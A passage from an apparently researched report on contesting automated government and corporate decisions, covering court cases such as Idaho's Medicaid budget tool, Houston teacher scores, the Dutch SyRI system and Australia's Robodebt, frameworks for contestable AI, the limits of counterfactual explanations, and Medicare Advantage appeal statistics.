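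The federal court first restored the plaintiffs' earlier budgets and barred cuts until the department had released the documents behind its calculations and sent notices that the court approved. An appeals court upheld the order in 2015 because the department's notice had not explained why budgets fell.

The disclosures showed how the software worked, and the US District Court for the District of Idaho described it in detail in *K.W. ex rel. D.W. v. Armstrong*. An assessor visits the participant, ticks boxes on a form of about six pages and enters the answers into a computer. The software starts from a fixed sum and adds or subtracts an amount for each answer. One plaintiff's calculation started at $24,476.75. The software subtracted $3,190.68 for her age and added $8,881.87 for her living situation, bringing the total to $30,167.94 before the remaining adjustments.

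The department had built this formula from 3,512 participants' records. It threw out about 1,300 as plainly wrong, and further losses left only 733 usable records, about a fifth of the original set. One of the faulty records gave a participant a budget of $24 million. The department argued that the final sample was still statistically adequate. Judge B. Lynn Winmill replied that so many known errors suggested unknown ones and poor quality control. The department's own staff estimated that the tool set inadequate budgets for 10% to 15% of participants, but the department had never checked how many people this affected. When it pointed out that the average participant spent less than the budget allowed, Winmill answered that "averages do not negate specifics".

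Appeals were important with a tool like this. Staff used to reconsider the software's budgets on request, and 62% of the budgets they reconsidered rose. People with the worst budgets may have been more likely to ask, so that share is not the tool's overall error rate. The department abolished this step. After that, a manager could raise a budget only if "health and safety" required it, a phrase that neither the legislature nor the department had defined. The manager did not have to give reasons for refusing. A hearing officer could send the case back but could not change the budget.

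Almost 39% of participants had no legal guardian, and nobody paid the people who might help them appeal. When a lawyer asked a department manager how the department ensured that people without an advocate could appeal, she answered, "I'm not aware that we do anything."

The department also barred participants from using the assessment booklet at hearings because its publisher, Houghton Mifflin Harcourt, feared copying and coaching. Winmill applied the *Mathews* test and ruled against the ban. The risk of error was high because assessors copied scores by hand from many pages to worksheets, and a few points could change a budget by thousands of dollars. Participants could not prove an error without the booklet, and the court could protect the publisher by restricting access to the scoring pages and forbidding wider disclosure.

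In March 2016 Winmill ruled that the tool's unreliability violated due process. He gave the department 90 days to file plans for access to the booklet, a committed helper for each person who appeals, a written definition of "health and safety", and an improved and regularly tested tool. He also rejected the department's third draft notice because it let assessors tick a box to confirm a change in someone's abilities without stating the evidence. But he would not rule that every cut made for budgetary reasons was unlawful, since a state may limit what it spends.

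### Houston's teacher scores

The Houston Independent School District used software to estimate how much each teacher improved pupils' test results. A private company, SAS, calculated the scores by comparing the average progress of a teacher's pupils with the state average, and the district sorted teachers into five bands. For two years, student performance made up half of a teacher's appraisal.

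The district wanted to keep no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective, and it defined effectiveness by these scores. The local union and nine teachers sued in 2014. *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a decision of the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas, records that SAS refused to show its code to the teachers or the district, and that the district did not audit the results. The teachers' expert could not reproduce the scores, despite having far more access than any teacher would. The district also told teachers that it would not correct individual scores once they were calculated, because rerunning the analysis would cost money and might change everyone else's results.

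The court compared the teachers to two air traffic controllers whom the government had dismissed after drug tests. An appeals court had overturned those dismissals because the laboratory samples no longer existed, so the controllers could not have them retested. Teachers likewise could not check their scores without the data and calculations behind them. The district objected that the Constitution did not entitle teachers to put SAS out of business by exposing its secrets. The court agreed, and reasoned that the proper remedy was to overturn the policy "while leaving the trade secrets intact". On that reasoning, a supplier may keep its method secret, but a public employer may not then dismiss people based on its results.

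The teachers lost their other claims. They argued that the scores were biased against some kinds of classroom, swung from year to year and disagreed with other measures of good teaching. To reject that argument, the court needed only to find a rational link between the scores and the aim of employing effective teachers, and it accepted that governments may use "blunt tools". So the teachers could contest whether SAS had calculated a score correctly, but could not get the court to reject the measure for being a poor one. This is the limit of judicial review described above, and it affects any attempt to use procedural rights against a badly chosen system.

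The 2017 ruling let the procedural claim go forward without finally deciding it. The district settled that October, agreeing not to dismiss teachers based on scores they could not independently test or challenge, to set up an appraisal panel that included teachers, and to pay $237,000 in legal costs, according to the national union's announcement, AFT's *Federal Suit Settlement*. The district had already ended its contract with SAS in 2016 and had not replaced it, as Loewus (2017) reported in *Houston District Settles Lawsuit With Teachers' Union Over Value-Added Scores*.

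### The Dutch fraud detector

SyRI (from the Dutch for "system risk indication") was a legal instrument that let Dutch public bodies combine their records to look for people likely to be committing benefit, allowance or tax fraud. In a 2012 report quoted in OpenGlobalRights' *Landmark judgment from Netherlands on digital welfare states*, a ministry expected an earlier version to cut administrative costs, and to deter fraud if people knew that the government was "monitoring behind the scenes".

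A coalition of civil society groups challenged the legislation itself, so the case did not depend on anyone having been wrongly accused. The groups relied on Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life and allows the state to interfere only where the interference is lawful and necessary for a legitimate aim. Fighting fraud is a legitimate aim, but in February 2020 the court found that the law did not strike a fair balance between that aim and private life (The Hague District Court, *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights*, 2020). According to *Dutch Court Rules Welfare Surveillance System Violates ECHR*, a summary by the campaign group Liberties, the law failed because outsiders could not see or check how the system worked, and because its use in so-called problem neighbourhoods carried a substantial risk of discrimination by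 income and ethnicity.

The court declared the SyRI provisions non-binding, which removed the system's legal basis for everyone. But the order covered only one article of the Dutch act on work and income agencies and one chapter of the decree under it, according to the legal blog Rechtenadvies (2020), so the state kept its other powers to share data. The government did not appeal.

Courts mostly deal with harm to specific people, which makes it hard to challenge a system in the general interest. Verfassungsblog's *Proactive Contestation of AI Decision-making* (2022) argues that few bodies other than professional campaign organisations have the money and expertise to do so.

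### Robodebt

Australians on unemployment or student benefits report their income every two weeks, and each payment depends on what they earned in that fortnight. From 2015 the government compared these reports with annual figures from the tax office, in a scheme the press named Robodebt. If the two did not match and the person could not supply old payslips, the software spread the year's earnings evenly over 26 fortnights and treated the difference as an overpayment.

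Averaging produces false debts whenever someone's income varies. For example, a student might earn A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then stop work and correctly report no income while on benefits for the other half. The average is A$500 a fortnight, so it looks as if the student hid A$500 in each of the 13 fortnights on benefits. In such cases the agency demanded repayment, and the student had to prove that the debt did not exist.

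Some people challenged their debts and won. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard benefit appeals, ruled in several cases that averaging could not by itself prove a debt. The government did not appeal his decisions or change the scheme. The tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so other people could not cite them. In 2019 Madeleine Masterton took her case to the Federal Court, and the government cancelled her debt, which left the court nothing to decide.

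Deanna Amato's case got further. In November 2019 the government conceded that her debt was invalid, and the Federal Court declared it invalid because averaged income was not a sufficient basis for it. The order applied only to her, but the government had no answer to the same argument from anyone else, and that month it stopped relying on averaging alone. In 2020 it promised to refund about 470,000 debts, worth about A$721 million. It then settled a class action, and in 2025 agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation.

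In July 2023 a royal commission, a public inquiry that can compel evidence, called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It found that government lawyers had warned before the scheme began that averaging did not fit the legislation. It recommended a clear route for people to seek review of automated decisions and a body to audit such systems. Individual appeals had exposed the legal error two years before the scheme changed, but they did not correct it because the agency could lose a case, drop that person's debt and keep sending the same demand to others.

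### Who writes the replacement

None of these courts designed a new system. The Hague court removed a system's legal basis, and the Australian court declared a debt invalid. The Texas court only let the teachers' claim go forward, and the district agreed in the settlement to stop dismissing teachers based on scores they could not check. Winmill went furthest, but he only ordered the department to write plans. He thought a tool both sides agreed on would be "far superior" to one he imposed.

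Courts have good reasons to send a decision back to the agency instead of making a new one themselves. Judges know little about care budgets or school appraisal, and officials answer to elected governments for how they spend public money. A remand also holds the agency accountable for its old decision while still letting it make the new one. The weakness is that the challenger then depends on the agency that has just lost the case.

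Idaho shows how long that can take. The parties settled, and in January 2017 the court approved a deal in which the department aimed to have a new tool within two years. After three years, it was not ready. Before the pandemic, the department asked for a deadline of January 2023, and it later asked for January 2024. The plaintiffs wanted the work finished in 120 days, and the court chose June 2022, according to the US District Court for the District of Idaho's *K.W. v. Armstrong*, a 2021 order. At least some of the delay was not obstruction, since a state council that speaks for disabled people and their families supported extra time to restructure services, according to the same court's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2020).

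The department missed that deadline too. The US District Court for the District of Idaho explained why in *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2025). Idaho had accepted extra federal money during the pandemic, and the federal Medicaid agency required it to run the old and new assessments side by side for a time. Instead of asking the court for an extension, the department waited until that condition expired in 2024.

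The secrecy problem returned with the new assessment, because the professional association that owned it refused to let participants see the user's manual. In August 2023 the court told the parties to plan for disclosing the manual when a notice of a cut raised concerns about the assessor. Idaho Business Review's *Federal judge makes ruling on Idaho Medicaid lawsuit* (2023) reported that, if they could not agree, the department could offer participants independent assessors with access to the manual. Its other option was to look for another tool. The court wrote that a plan to set budgets with a hidden manual "defies logic and is antithetical to principles of due process", as quoted in ACLU of Idaho's *Medicaid holds online update on assessment tool* (2025). The association then stopped working with Idaho, and the department had to start again.

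A working group that included the plaintiffs' lawyers compared three tools before the department chose one, but it seems nobody asked whether participants would be allowed to read the manual. A contract term would have settled this in advance. Lawfare recommends that governments require contestability when they buy a system and forbid contractors from using trade secrecy claims to obstruct it.

In November 2024 the court appointed a special master, an outside expert who helps the parties carry out an order and reports to the judge. In March 2025 Winmill held the department in contempt for not taking every reasonable step, though he said it was a close call whether it had substantially complied. As a sanction, he ordered it to pay a year of the plaintiffs' legal costs for monitoring the settlement. He refused to rewrite the interim rules on budgets because that would have diverted staff from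 building the new tool. After thirteen years on the case, he wrote that "federal courts aren't at their best when supervising complex settlement agreements" that aim to reform whole departments. In September 2025 the state was still briefing the public on how it would choose a tool.

The settlement did protect participants while they waited, by letting them keep their budgets from before the disputed tool if those were higher. Without this protection, each missed deadline would have reduced their care. But the delay also gave some Idaho lawmakers an argument for cutting payments to care providers. In 2026 lawmakers proposed a cut of $21.8 million, and News From The States reports that some of them justified it by saying that earlier pay rises had been meant to accompany the new tool.

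An agency that replaces a defeated system can also face a new dispute. In August 2023 Houston's teachers' union sued over a new appraisal system that the district's state-appointed leadership had approved. This time the union complained that the district had not consulted teachers as state law requires, according to Houston Landing's *HISD teachers union sues district over new educator evaluation system*. Community Impact's *Harris County judge issues temporary order halting Houston ISD evaluation system* (2023) reported that a judge blocked the system until a hearing in September.

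### A general right to contest

Most of these challengers needed years, lawyers and a government defendant. American proposals at the time relied mainly on system-wide measures such as audits and impact assessments. Kaminski and Urban argue that people also need an individual right to contest decisions, including those made by private companies. The Idaho case supports their argument, because an audit that looked only at averages could have passed the budget tool while hundreds of people received too little. In a passage that Verfassungsblog quotes, Kaminski and Urban add that individual challenges reveal whether a system is "unfair, inconsistent, arbitrary, unpredictable, or irrational", so these challenges also inform regulators.

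In Robodebt, however, the government learned from individual wins that its method was unlawful, and nothing obliged it to change the method. An individual right to challenge decisions therefore works badly unless someone can act on the pattern across cases, and system-wide regulation is one way to ensure that.

Kaminski and Urban classify procedures for contesting decisions in two ways. The first, discussed in the first section, is whether a procedure only lets people object or also gives them grounds for objecting. The second is how far it relies on precise rules rather than open standards. US law on credit card bills combines grounds with precise rules, because it lists what counts as a billing error and sets deadlines for disputes. The US procedure for removing material from websites over copyright also fixes each step, but it mostly regulates the exchange of notices between the two sides.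 Article 22 of the GDPR gives a right to contest without fixed steps or its own grounds. The European right to have search engines remove links to outdated or irrelevant information about oneself provides grounds but states them broadly.

Precise rules work well for large numbers of similar disputes and leave the decision-maker less room to stall. A standard can accommodate unusual cases that such rules handle badly. But leaving a standard undefined caused problems in Idaho, where appeals depended on one manager's own idea of "health and safety" until the court demanded a definition.

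In April 2025 the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that oversees how US federal agencies are run, issued memorandum M-25-21 on their use of AI. For "high-impact" systems, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety, agencies must give the people affected timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate. The memorandum does not define "timely" or list grounds of appeal. It replaced a 2024 memorandum and dropped its instruction to notify people when AI contributed to a decision against them. Due process and the statutes behind particular benefits still require notice of the decision itself, but a person may not learn that software was involved.

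The memorandum instructs federal agencies and does not bind state or local bodies, so it would not have helped the plaintiffs in Idaho or Houston. Lawfare had recommended that federal officials require contestability from states that run federal programmes such as Medicaid.

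## How is a system built so that its decisions can be contested?

Idaho's health department could have avoided the dispute over the hidden manual when it chose its assessment tool. Developers and deployers make many other choices just as early that affect people who later challenge a decision, such as what data the software stores, who can override it and what a refusal letter says. Since about 2017, researchers in design, law and computer science have studied how to make these choices with future challenges in mind.

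In 2017, while designing a tool that assesses therapists, Hirsch and colleagues wanted people to be able to correct its predictions before anyone acted on them. They assumed that the tool would sometimes be wrong, and that a mistake could have serious consequences for both the therapist and whoever was accountable for the result. The tool could help by showing its confidence in each prediction, so that people knew which ones to check.

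Almada (2019), in *Human intervention in automated decision-making*, applied contestability by design to people's legal right to have a human step in, because that right achieves little if people lack the information to use it and the human who steps in may also be biased.

In his doctoral thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Contestable Artificial Intelligence*, Alfrink (2024) presents a framework that he and his colleagues drew from earlier research. The framework lists five features a system should have and six practices for the people who build and run it.

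### Five features, applied to the closed account

The framework's built-in safeguards limit what software can do on its own. The ride-hailing company could send every proposed account closure through a second program, run by a different organisation, that compares the driver's route with the city's list of closed roads. If the two programs disagreed about a detour, the case would go to an employee and the account would stay open, so the driver would have kept working without having to complain. The outside program would also keep its own list of proposed account closures, which a regulator could compare with the company's.

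Interactive control lets people intervene directly in a result. It mainly serves staff, who could reject a fraud flag and have that rejection used the next time the company trains the program. The driver could have a weaker form of control, such as an app prompt after a flagged trip to explain the longer route. Explaining that the bridge was shut is much easier on the day than months later.

Explanations must tell the driver that the company has made a decision, what its grounds were, and how to contest it. They should also cover the company's part in the decision. A list of flagged trips explains the program's result, but the driver also needs to know which contract term the company relied on and whether an employee looked at the case.

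After the decision, the driver can object by requesting human review or intervention. The framework requires a competent reviewer and an exchange with the driver, so someone must answer the driver's point about the bridge. Appealing takes work, and the driver has just lost their income, so the framework also includes live conversations with the decision-maker and representation by a third party such as a union.

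Tools for scrutiny serve people who want to examine the whole system. For the fraud program, these tools would include a description of the trips that developers trained it on, its current error rates, and a comparison with employees' judgments of the same trips. If the company has good reason to keep its detour threshold secret, it could use a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic technique, to show that it applied the same rule to every driver without revealing the rule.

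### Six practices, applied to the same company

Ex-ante safeguards are set before anyone writes code. The company would work out what a wrong closure does to a driver and, because the harm is serious, make contestability a condition for accepting the finished software. If nobody could say who would hear a driver's appeal, the software would not launch. Certification is another safeguard, but a weak one, because it is usually voluntary and certifiers struggle to enforce their standards.

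The framework's second practice is an "agonistic" approach to development. In political theory, the term describes conflict between opponents who accept each other as legitimate. Drivers and engineers would argue over what counts as a suspicious detour while the definition can still change, and drivers would probably raise roadworks early on as a reason for detours. One consultation is not enough, since the company can hold it for show and drivers who depend on the company for work may not speak freely.

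Quality assurance during development means testing with these disputes in mind. The company could run the detector on trips from weeks when many roads were closed and check whether passengers give lower ratings to drivers with foreign accents. It could then try the program in one city without letting it close any accounts.

After deployment, quality assurance relies on monitoring, and the monitoring data include successful appeals. If most of the closures that reviewers overturn involve closed roads, the detector needs a map of roadworks. Houston's school district did the opposite when it refused to correct individual teachers' scores.

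Risk mitigation deals with the people around the software. Support agents would learn that a fraud flag marks an unusual route and does not prove dishonesty, and drivers would learn how the company uses ratings. Third-party oversight applies at every stage. For example, a regulator or another trusted outsider could inspect the detour threshold that the company will not publish.

The framework does not rank these eleven elements or specify how much of each is enough. The safeguard matters most to the driver because it works before the driver's income stops. A company that wanted its decisions to look contestable at little cost would probably choose the appeal form.

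### What a decision record must hold

Most of these features depend on a record that the system makes at the time of the decision, because a record put together later may show only what the current version of the software would do.

| Item | In the driver's case | What the driver could not challenge without it |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The release of the fraud program that was running that morning | A fault that the company has since repaired |
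| Inputs | The flagged trips, the expected routes, and the ratings behind the average | A wrong or misleading fact |
| Rule or threshold | The minimum rating and the number of flags that closes an account | The company's failure to follow its own rule, or the rule itself |
| Human involvement | Who looked at the case, when, what they saw and whether they could change the result | A claim that a person made the decision |
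| Reasons | The contract term and why these trips breach it | The judgement that the conduct was fraud |

*Contesting Black-Box AI Decisions* (Dignum, Michael and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes challenges to the input, the algorithm and the output. The driver's complaint about the bridge concerns the input, because the program never received the fact that mattered. A complaint that the program flags too many honest drivers concerns the algorithm. A driver who accepts the input and the algorithm can still challenge the output, arguing that closing the account is too harsh a response to four detours. Without a record, the company could answer each complaint by blaming a different part of the system.

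An expert who has the model version, the inputs and the rule can run the decision again, which the teachers' expert in Houston could not do. If the rerun gives a different result from the one the company sent, the driver has grounds to challenge the decision even without understanding how the program works.

The record should include any human involvement, because it affects the driver's legal rights and where the mistake may lie. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) points out that a person may misuse a good prediction or make up for a bad one. An entry reading "reviewed by staff" does not show which happened. If the log shows that an employee had the case open for four seconds, the driver can argue that nobody reviewed it.

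### Why an explanation is not enough

Suppose a bank scores loan applicants with this formula and lends to anyone who reaches 15:

score = 0.5 × income in thousands − 2 × missed payments

An applicant earns 34,000 a year, and her file shows two missed payments. She gets 17 points for her income and loses 4 for the missed payments, which leaves 13, and the bank refuses the loan. It writes to her that it would have approved her with an income of 38,000. This is true, since she would have scored 19 − 4 = 15. But the missed payments belong to another customer with the same name. Without them, she would have scored 17 and got the loan.

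The letter contains a counterfactual explanation, the kind of comparison that the EU's highest court has suggested might be enough to explain an automated decision. In this case it doesn't reveal the error, so the applicant may well conclude that she has to earn more. If she earns another 4,000 a year, the bank will approve her, but the wrong entry will still lower her score by four points in every later application.

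Computer scientists call advice of this kind recourse. It explains how a person can get a different decision next time, on the assumption that this one was correct, whereas a person who contests a decision suspects it was wrong.

The bank could have explained, just as truthfully, that with one missed payment instead of two, the applicant would have scored 17 − 2 = 15. That would have alerted her to the mistake, because she has never missed a payment. Programs that generate counterfactuals usually look for the smallest change that flips the result, and what counts as smallest depends on the measure. Raising her income by 12% is a smaller percentage change than halving her missed payments, but removing one missed payment takes fewer steps than adding four thousand to her income. The choice of measure would therefore determine whether she finds out about the mistake.

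Huang and Grote discuss a similar case in which a bank refuses a mortgage because its records show too high a ratio of debt to income. Clerical errors are more or less random, so no rule for choosing counterfactuals will reliably expose them. Huang and Grote recommend that the bank show applicants their records and ask whether they are correct. In the loan example, the lender could do this in one line of the letter.

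A deployer can also choose an explanation that suits it, which the literature calls explanation hacking. Several counterfactuals are usually true at once, and a bank that wants to avoid disputes can give a rejected applicant only the one about income. Checking for discrimination can require many comparisons. Huang and Grote give the example of a model that rejects a woman who is not white. It would still have rejected her if only her race or only her sex had been different, but it would have accepted a white man. Testing one characteristic at a time would miss this. Covering every combination takes seven tests for three suspect characteristics with one alternative each, and 1,023 tests for ten.

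### Evidence that should reopen or reverse a decision

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, ask what evidence would oblige a decision-maker, by its own standards, to change a decision. A bank, for example, wants to lend to people who will repay. It cannot know who will, so it aims to lend when p(x), the probability that an applicant with characteristics x will repay, is above a threshold τ. It does not know p(x) either, so it lends when p̂(x̃) > τ, where p̂ is a model's estimate of p and x̃ is the applicant's file, which may contain mistakes.

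A refusal can therefore be wrong in two ways. It is "normatively" contestable if the applicant would have repaid. It is "epistemically" contestable if her true characteristics give a probability above τ, because the bank then misjudged the information it meant to use.

Common explanation methods cannot establish either, as a small example adapted from theirs shows. Suppose a single number x between 0 and 1 describes each applicant, the true probability of repayment equals x, and the bank's threshold is 0.5. The bank's faulty model estimates 2x for applicants below 0.5 and 2 − 2x for the others. An applicant at 0.2 gets an estimate of 0.4, and the bank refuses her. She learns that it would have accepted someone at 0.26, whose estimate is 0.52. Two people so alike should get the same answer, so the model has made a mistake. The bank was right to refuse her and would be wrong to accept the applicant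 at 0.26, whose true chance of repaying is only 26%.

Freiesleben and colleagues prove similar limits for two other methods. LIME approximates a model near one person with a simple linear formula, and Anchors finds conditions that are enough to fix the result. Even if a person is right about what should matter, an explanation that conflicts with their intuition proves only that the model makes an error somewhere near their case. In a test on a public German credit dataset, a rejected applicant would have got the loan by asking for 1,382 instead of 1,344. The model was a decision tree that they had let grow without limit, and its accuracy was 68%, below the 70% that approving everyone would achieve. The test shows that such cases can occur, but not how common they are in banks.

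They then name three kinds of evidence that can justify a reversal. The simplest is evidence that a fact is wrong. If the applicant proves that the missed payments are not hers, the bank's formula gives 17. To keep refusing her, the bank would have to reject the formula it relies on. They say that for this kind of challenge, people need to see their data and try other values in the model, which they call what-if access. The applicant's best first query would be her true details, because if the model returned 17, she would know that the bank's file differs from them.

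Another kind is evidence that the model never considered. An applicant with two genuine missed payments might show that both fell in a month when her employer failed to pay her. The argument for counting such evidence is that a decision based on more evidence should, on average, be wrong no more often than one based on less. But the proof of this assumes that the decision-maker uses both sets of evidence perfectly, and a bank has no formula for weighing late wages. In practice, the applicant and the bank would have to negotiate.

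The remaining kind, predictive multiplicity, comes from the other models that developers could have trained. There are usually many that perform equally well but disagree about particular people. Suppose that 30 of 100 such models would approve an applicant and 70 would refuse her. Whichever decision is correct, at least 30 of the models are wrong, so a model drawn at random from the set has at least a 30% chance of being wrong about her, provided that her data are right and the bank has no good reason to prefer the model it chose. That is a strong reason to review a refusal, but hardly enough by itself to reverse it.

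Huang and Grote adopt a lower standard that fits such cases better. They count a decision as contestable once the person has enough information to start a review, even if it is not enough to overturn the decision. By that standard, the 30 dissenting models would suffice.

They also propose letting people submit several of their own queries to a model, with help from a case worker who knows the law, the statistics and earlier disputes. This would make it harder for the deployer to avoid scrutiny by offering one convenient counterfactual. But each answer reveals something about the model. In the loan example, an applicant who knew her own score and the scores for two well-chosen queries could work out the whole formula, so deployers would want to limit the number of queries. People with time and education would also probably make the best use of them.

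### Justification against a stated norm

Correcting the file helps the woman whose record includes someone else's missed payments, but not a man who earns 34,000 and did miss two payments six years ago. His data are right, his score is 13 and the explanation is complete. He wants to know why old missed payments should count as much as recent ones, and answering that requires a justification.

Dignum and colleagues give the example of a bank that refuses a loan because of the applicant's age. This reason explains the refusal but does not justify it under anti-discrimination law. To justify it, the bank would have to connect age to an acceptable policy, such as requiring borrowers to be legally adult or loans to end before the borrower retires. The applicant could then check whether the policy exists, is lawful and covers the case.

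Henin and Le Métayer argued in 2021 that contesting a decision requires norms from outside the system. If a lending model's decisions are judged only by the patterns it finds in past loans, the model is in effect the source of the rules it is judged by. Henin and Le Métayer built an interactive tool, Algocate, that uses stated norms to produce evidence for and against a decision.

Freiesleben and colleagues agree with building on norms but consider Algocate hard to use because someone has to write every relevant norm in formal logic and rank the strength of every argument. "Lend only to people likely to repay" can be tested statistically, but "treat applicants fairly" means different things to the bank and the applicant. Their own method avoids this problem by holding the bank to its existing standards, so it cannot help the man with the old missed payments if he objects to the standard itself.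 They acknowledge that people can also contest decisions on ethical grounds but don't address those grounds.

### Contesting by formal argument

Some computer scientists want to build the exchange of reasons into the software. Computational argumentation represents claims as points in a network, linked by support or attack, and calculates which claims to accept. Supporters, including Leofante and colleagues in a 2024 position paper, argue that it suits disputes because it handles conflicting reasons and people can follow and interact with it.

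Dignum and colleagues propose a scheme in which the deployer's representative and the affected person take turns making arguments. In the loan case, the bank would first claim that it should refuse the loan. The applicant would deny this, and the bank would have to give a reason, that she scored 13 and needs 15. She would then dispute the premise that she missed two payments, and the bank would point to its file. She would reply that the file mixes up two customers and produce proof of identity. If the bank had no stronger argument left, she would win.

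Unlike an ordinary appeal form, this procedure requires an answer to each objection. But the institution has to define in advance which kinds of argument count and which of two conflicting arguments is stronger. Dignum and colleagues accept that people may contest these definitions too. Their paper is a short proposal, and the definitions may leave out the difficult part of a real dispute.

*Contestability in Quantitative Argumentation* (Yin, Potyka and colleagues, 2025) presents an algorithm that adjusts a network of arguments to produce the result a person wants. Each argument in the network has a strength, and each link has a weight. In a film recommender, for example, good acting supports a film, and the weight of that link reflects how much the viewer cares about acting. The algorithm calculates how sensitive the result is to each weight, then adjusts the weights step by step until the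 result reaches the desired strength. It worked on artificial networks that imitated recommenders and simple neural networks.

This is sensible for film recommendations, because viewers know their own taste best, but it would be a mistake for a loan. If the bank's formula worked this way, the applicant could reach 15 by halving the penalty for missed payments from 2 points to 1. She would get the loan, but the wrong data would stay in her file, and if the bank kept the new weight, the penalty would also fall for everyone who really had missed payments. A method that allows new arguments would suit her better. Yin and colleagues mention one such system, which Freedman and colleagues built in 2025 to check factual claims with language models.

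### Putting a number on contestability

*Explainable AI Systems Must Be Contestable* (Moreira, Palatkina and colleagues, 2025) proposes a Contestability Assessment Score between 0 and 1. An organisation answers a questionnaire about eight properties of its system, divides each result by the maximum and adds them using fixed weights. Explainability has a weight of 0.30. Openness to contestation, traceability and built-in safeguards have 0.12 each, adaptivity and auditing 0.10 each, and ease of contestation and explanation quality 0.07 each.

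Moreira and colleagues apply the score to an unnamed hospital system that helps radiologists read chest X-rays. Clinicians can challenge its results, but patients cannot, and nobody tells patients that they might have a right to. The system scores 0.551. Changes they consider highly feasible, including a formal appeals process, would raise that only to 0.622. They project 0.927 for a more demanding set of changes, but that total counts openness at full weight even though they give it only one point out of two. Counting openness at half weight would lower the total to 0.867.

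The weights reflect a view that other properties depend on explainability, which is hard to reconcile with the finding that common explanations give weak grounds for reversing a decision. They also produce strange results. A system that nobody affected can challenge could score 0.30 + 0.12 + 0.10 + 0.07 = 0.59, more than the radiology system, if it had an interpretable model, thorough logs, external audits and excellent explanations. Moreira and colleagues say that users may choose other weights and that the answers are subjective. The questionnaire could still be useful as a checklist, since it covers fee waivers, deadlines and help in other languages, which a designer might forget. But the total could mislead a regulator who used it to compare two companies.

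### What deployers have tried

Few of these proposals have been tested in a real dispute. Huang and Grote's argument is conceptual. Freiesleben and colleagues used public data, Yin and colleagues used artificial networks, and Moreira and colleagues assigned their own scores to the systems. Alfrink's framework is based on a small number of academic papers, many of which include no practical tests, and Alfrink says that research on contestable AI has mostly dealt with general principles.

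His thesis also looks at practical examples, using three systems in Amsterdam. One adjusts the speed of public charging points for electric cars to the supply of solar power and the capacity of the grid. Researchers tested a display that explained the charging speed to drivers in real time. Drivers found it inadequate, partly because of when and how it gave the information and partly because they could not change the speed. The stakes were low, but the result fits the argument that an explanation without control is of limited use.

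Another system in Amsterdam uses cars with cameras that read number plates and check whether the owner has paid for parking. At first, the system did not allow for circumstances that might excuse a driver, such as stopping to unload. After launch, the city added a parking inspector, who looks at four photographs before the city issues a fine, and a web page where drivers can see the images and object.

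The city thus added two of the framework's features, human review and explanation, by correcting a system already in use. A team that had asked delivery drivers beforehand would probably have heard about unloading. But the camera cars are also evidence that a deployer can make a system more contestable later, at least when the system is a separate program that feeds into a decision and an inspector can review the photograph before anyone is fined.

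## Do appeals and human review correct wrong decisions?

In Amsterdam, a parking inspector looks at the photographs before the city fines anyone. Most organisations review a decision only after someone complains, so the share of wrongful refusals they correct is the share of wronged people who appeal multiplied by the share of those people who win.

Suppose a benefits agency wrongly refuses 5,000 people. If 10% of them appeal and 80% of those win, the agency corrects 400 of the wrong refusals, or 8%. Doubling the appeal rate to 20% with the same reviewers would raise the number of corrections to 800, while perfect reviewers at the original appeal rate would raise it only to 500.

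The agency could not do this calculation from its own statistics, which show what share of all refused people appealed and what share of all appellants won, but not which refusals were wrong.

### Refused medical care

Some of the best figures on appeals come from Medicare Advantage, the private plans through which many older Americans receive public health cover. Doctors must usually ask the insurer to approve costly treatment in advance. Insurers use AI to review some requests, but the published figures do not separate refusals by software from refusals by staff, so they are evidence about appeals in general.

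In 2024, Medicare Advantage insurers refused 4.1 million prior authorization requests in whole or in part, according to *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) by KFF, an American health policy research organisation. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of these refusals and did not appeal the other 3.6 million. The insurers wholly or partly reversed 80.7% of the refusals they reconsidered, which is about 380,000 reversals, or 9% of all refusals.

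*Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), a report by the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), found that people at 19 insurers appealed more often when they had just left hospital and needed a place in a skilled nursing facility. Even among these patients, more than four in five refusals went unchallenged. The last column of the table is the product of the previous two.

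| Refusals | Appealed | Reversed, among those appealed | Reversed, among all refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage, all insurers, 2024 (KFF) | 11.5% | 80.7% | 9.3% |
| Medicare Advantage, Kaiser plans only, 2024 (KFF) | 1.6% | 51.0% | 0.8% |
| Medicare Advantage, skilled nursing facilities, June 2024 (HHS OIG) | 18% | 95% | 17% |
| Traditional Medicare, run by the government, 2022 (KFF) | 6.4% | 28.7% | 1.8% |

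KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) gives newer figures, for 2025. Insurers reversed 67% of appealed refusals in Medicare Advantage, 47% in privately run Medicaid plans, and 43% in plans sold on the federal insurance marketplace. The 67% figure covers only the six largest Medicare Advantage insurers, leaves out urgent requests, and weights insurers by how many people they cover instead of how many appeals they receive, so the drop from 80.7% doesn't show that appeals have become less successful.

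No one can tell from the 2025 figures how many refusals the appeals corrected. The rules let insurers publish percentages without the number of appeals, so an insurer that reports 0% may have rejected every appeal or received none. The federal agency in charge has proposed requiring insurers to publish the number.

The gap between Medicare Advantage and the other two programmes may be partly due to how they handle failed appeals. If a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its own refusal, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer. The other programmes have no such automatic review. The inspector general has suggested that the prospect of independent review makes insurers take the first appeal more seriously, which would improve decisions even in cases that never reach the independent reviewer.

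### Why the reversal rate is not the error rate

As with Idaho's care budgets, people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the 80.7% reversal rate cannot be applied to all refusals.

A reversal also doesn't always mean the first decision was a mistake. An insurer may refuse a request because it lacks a scan or a hospital letter, then approve it once the doctor sends the missing document. In that case, the patient needed the treatment all along, but the insurer's refusal was correct given the documents it had.

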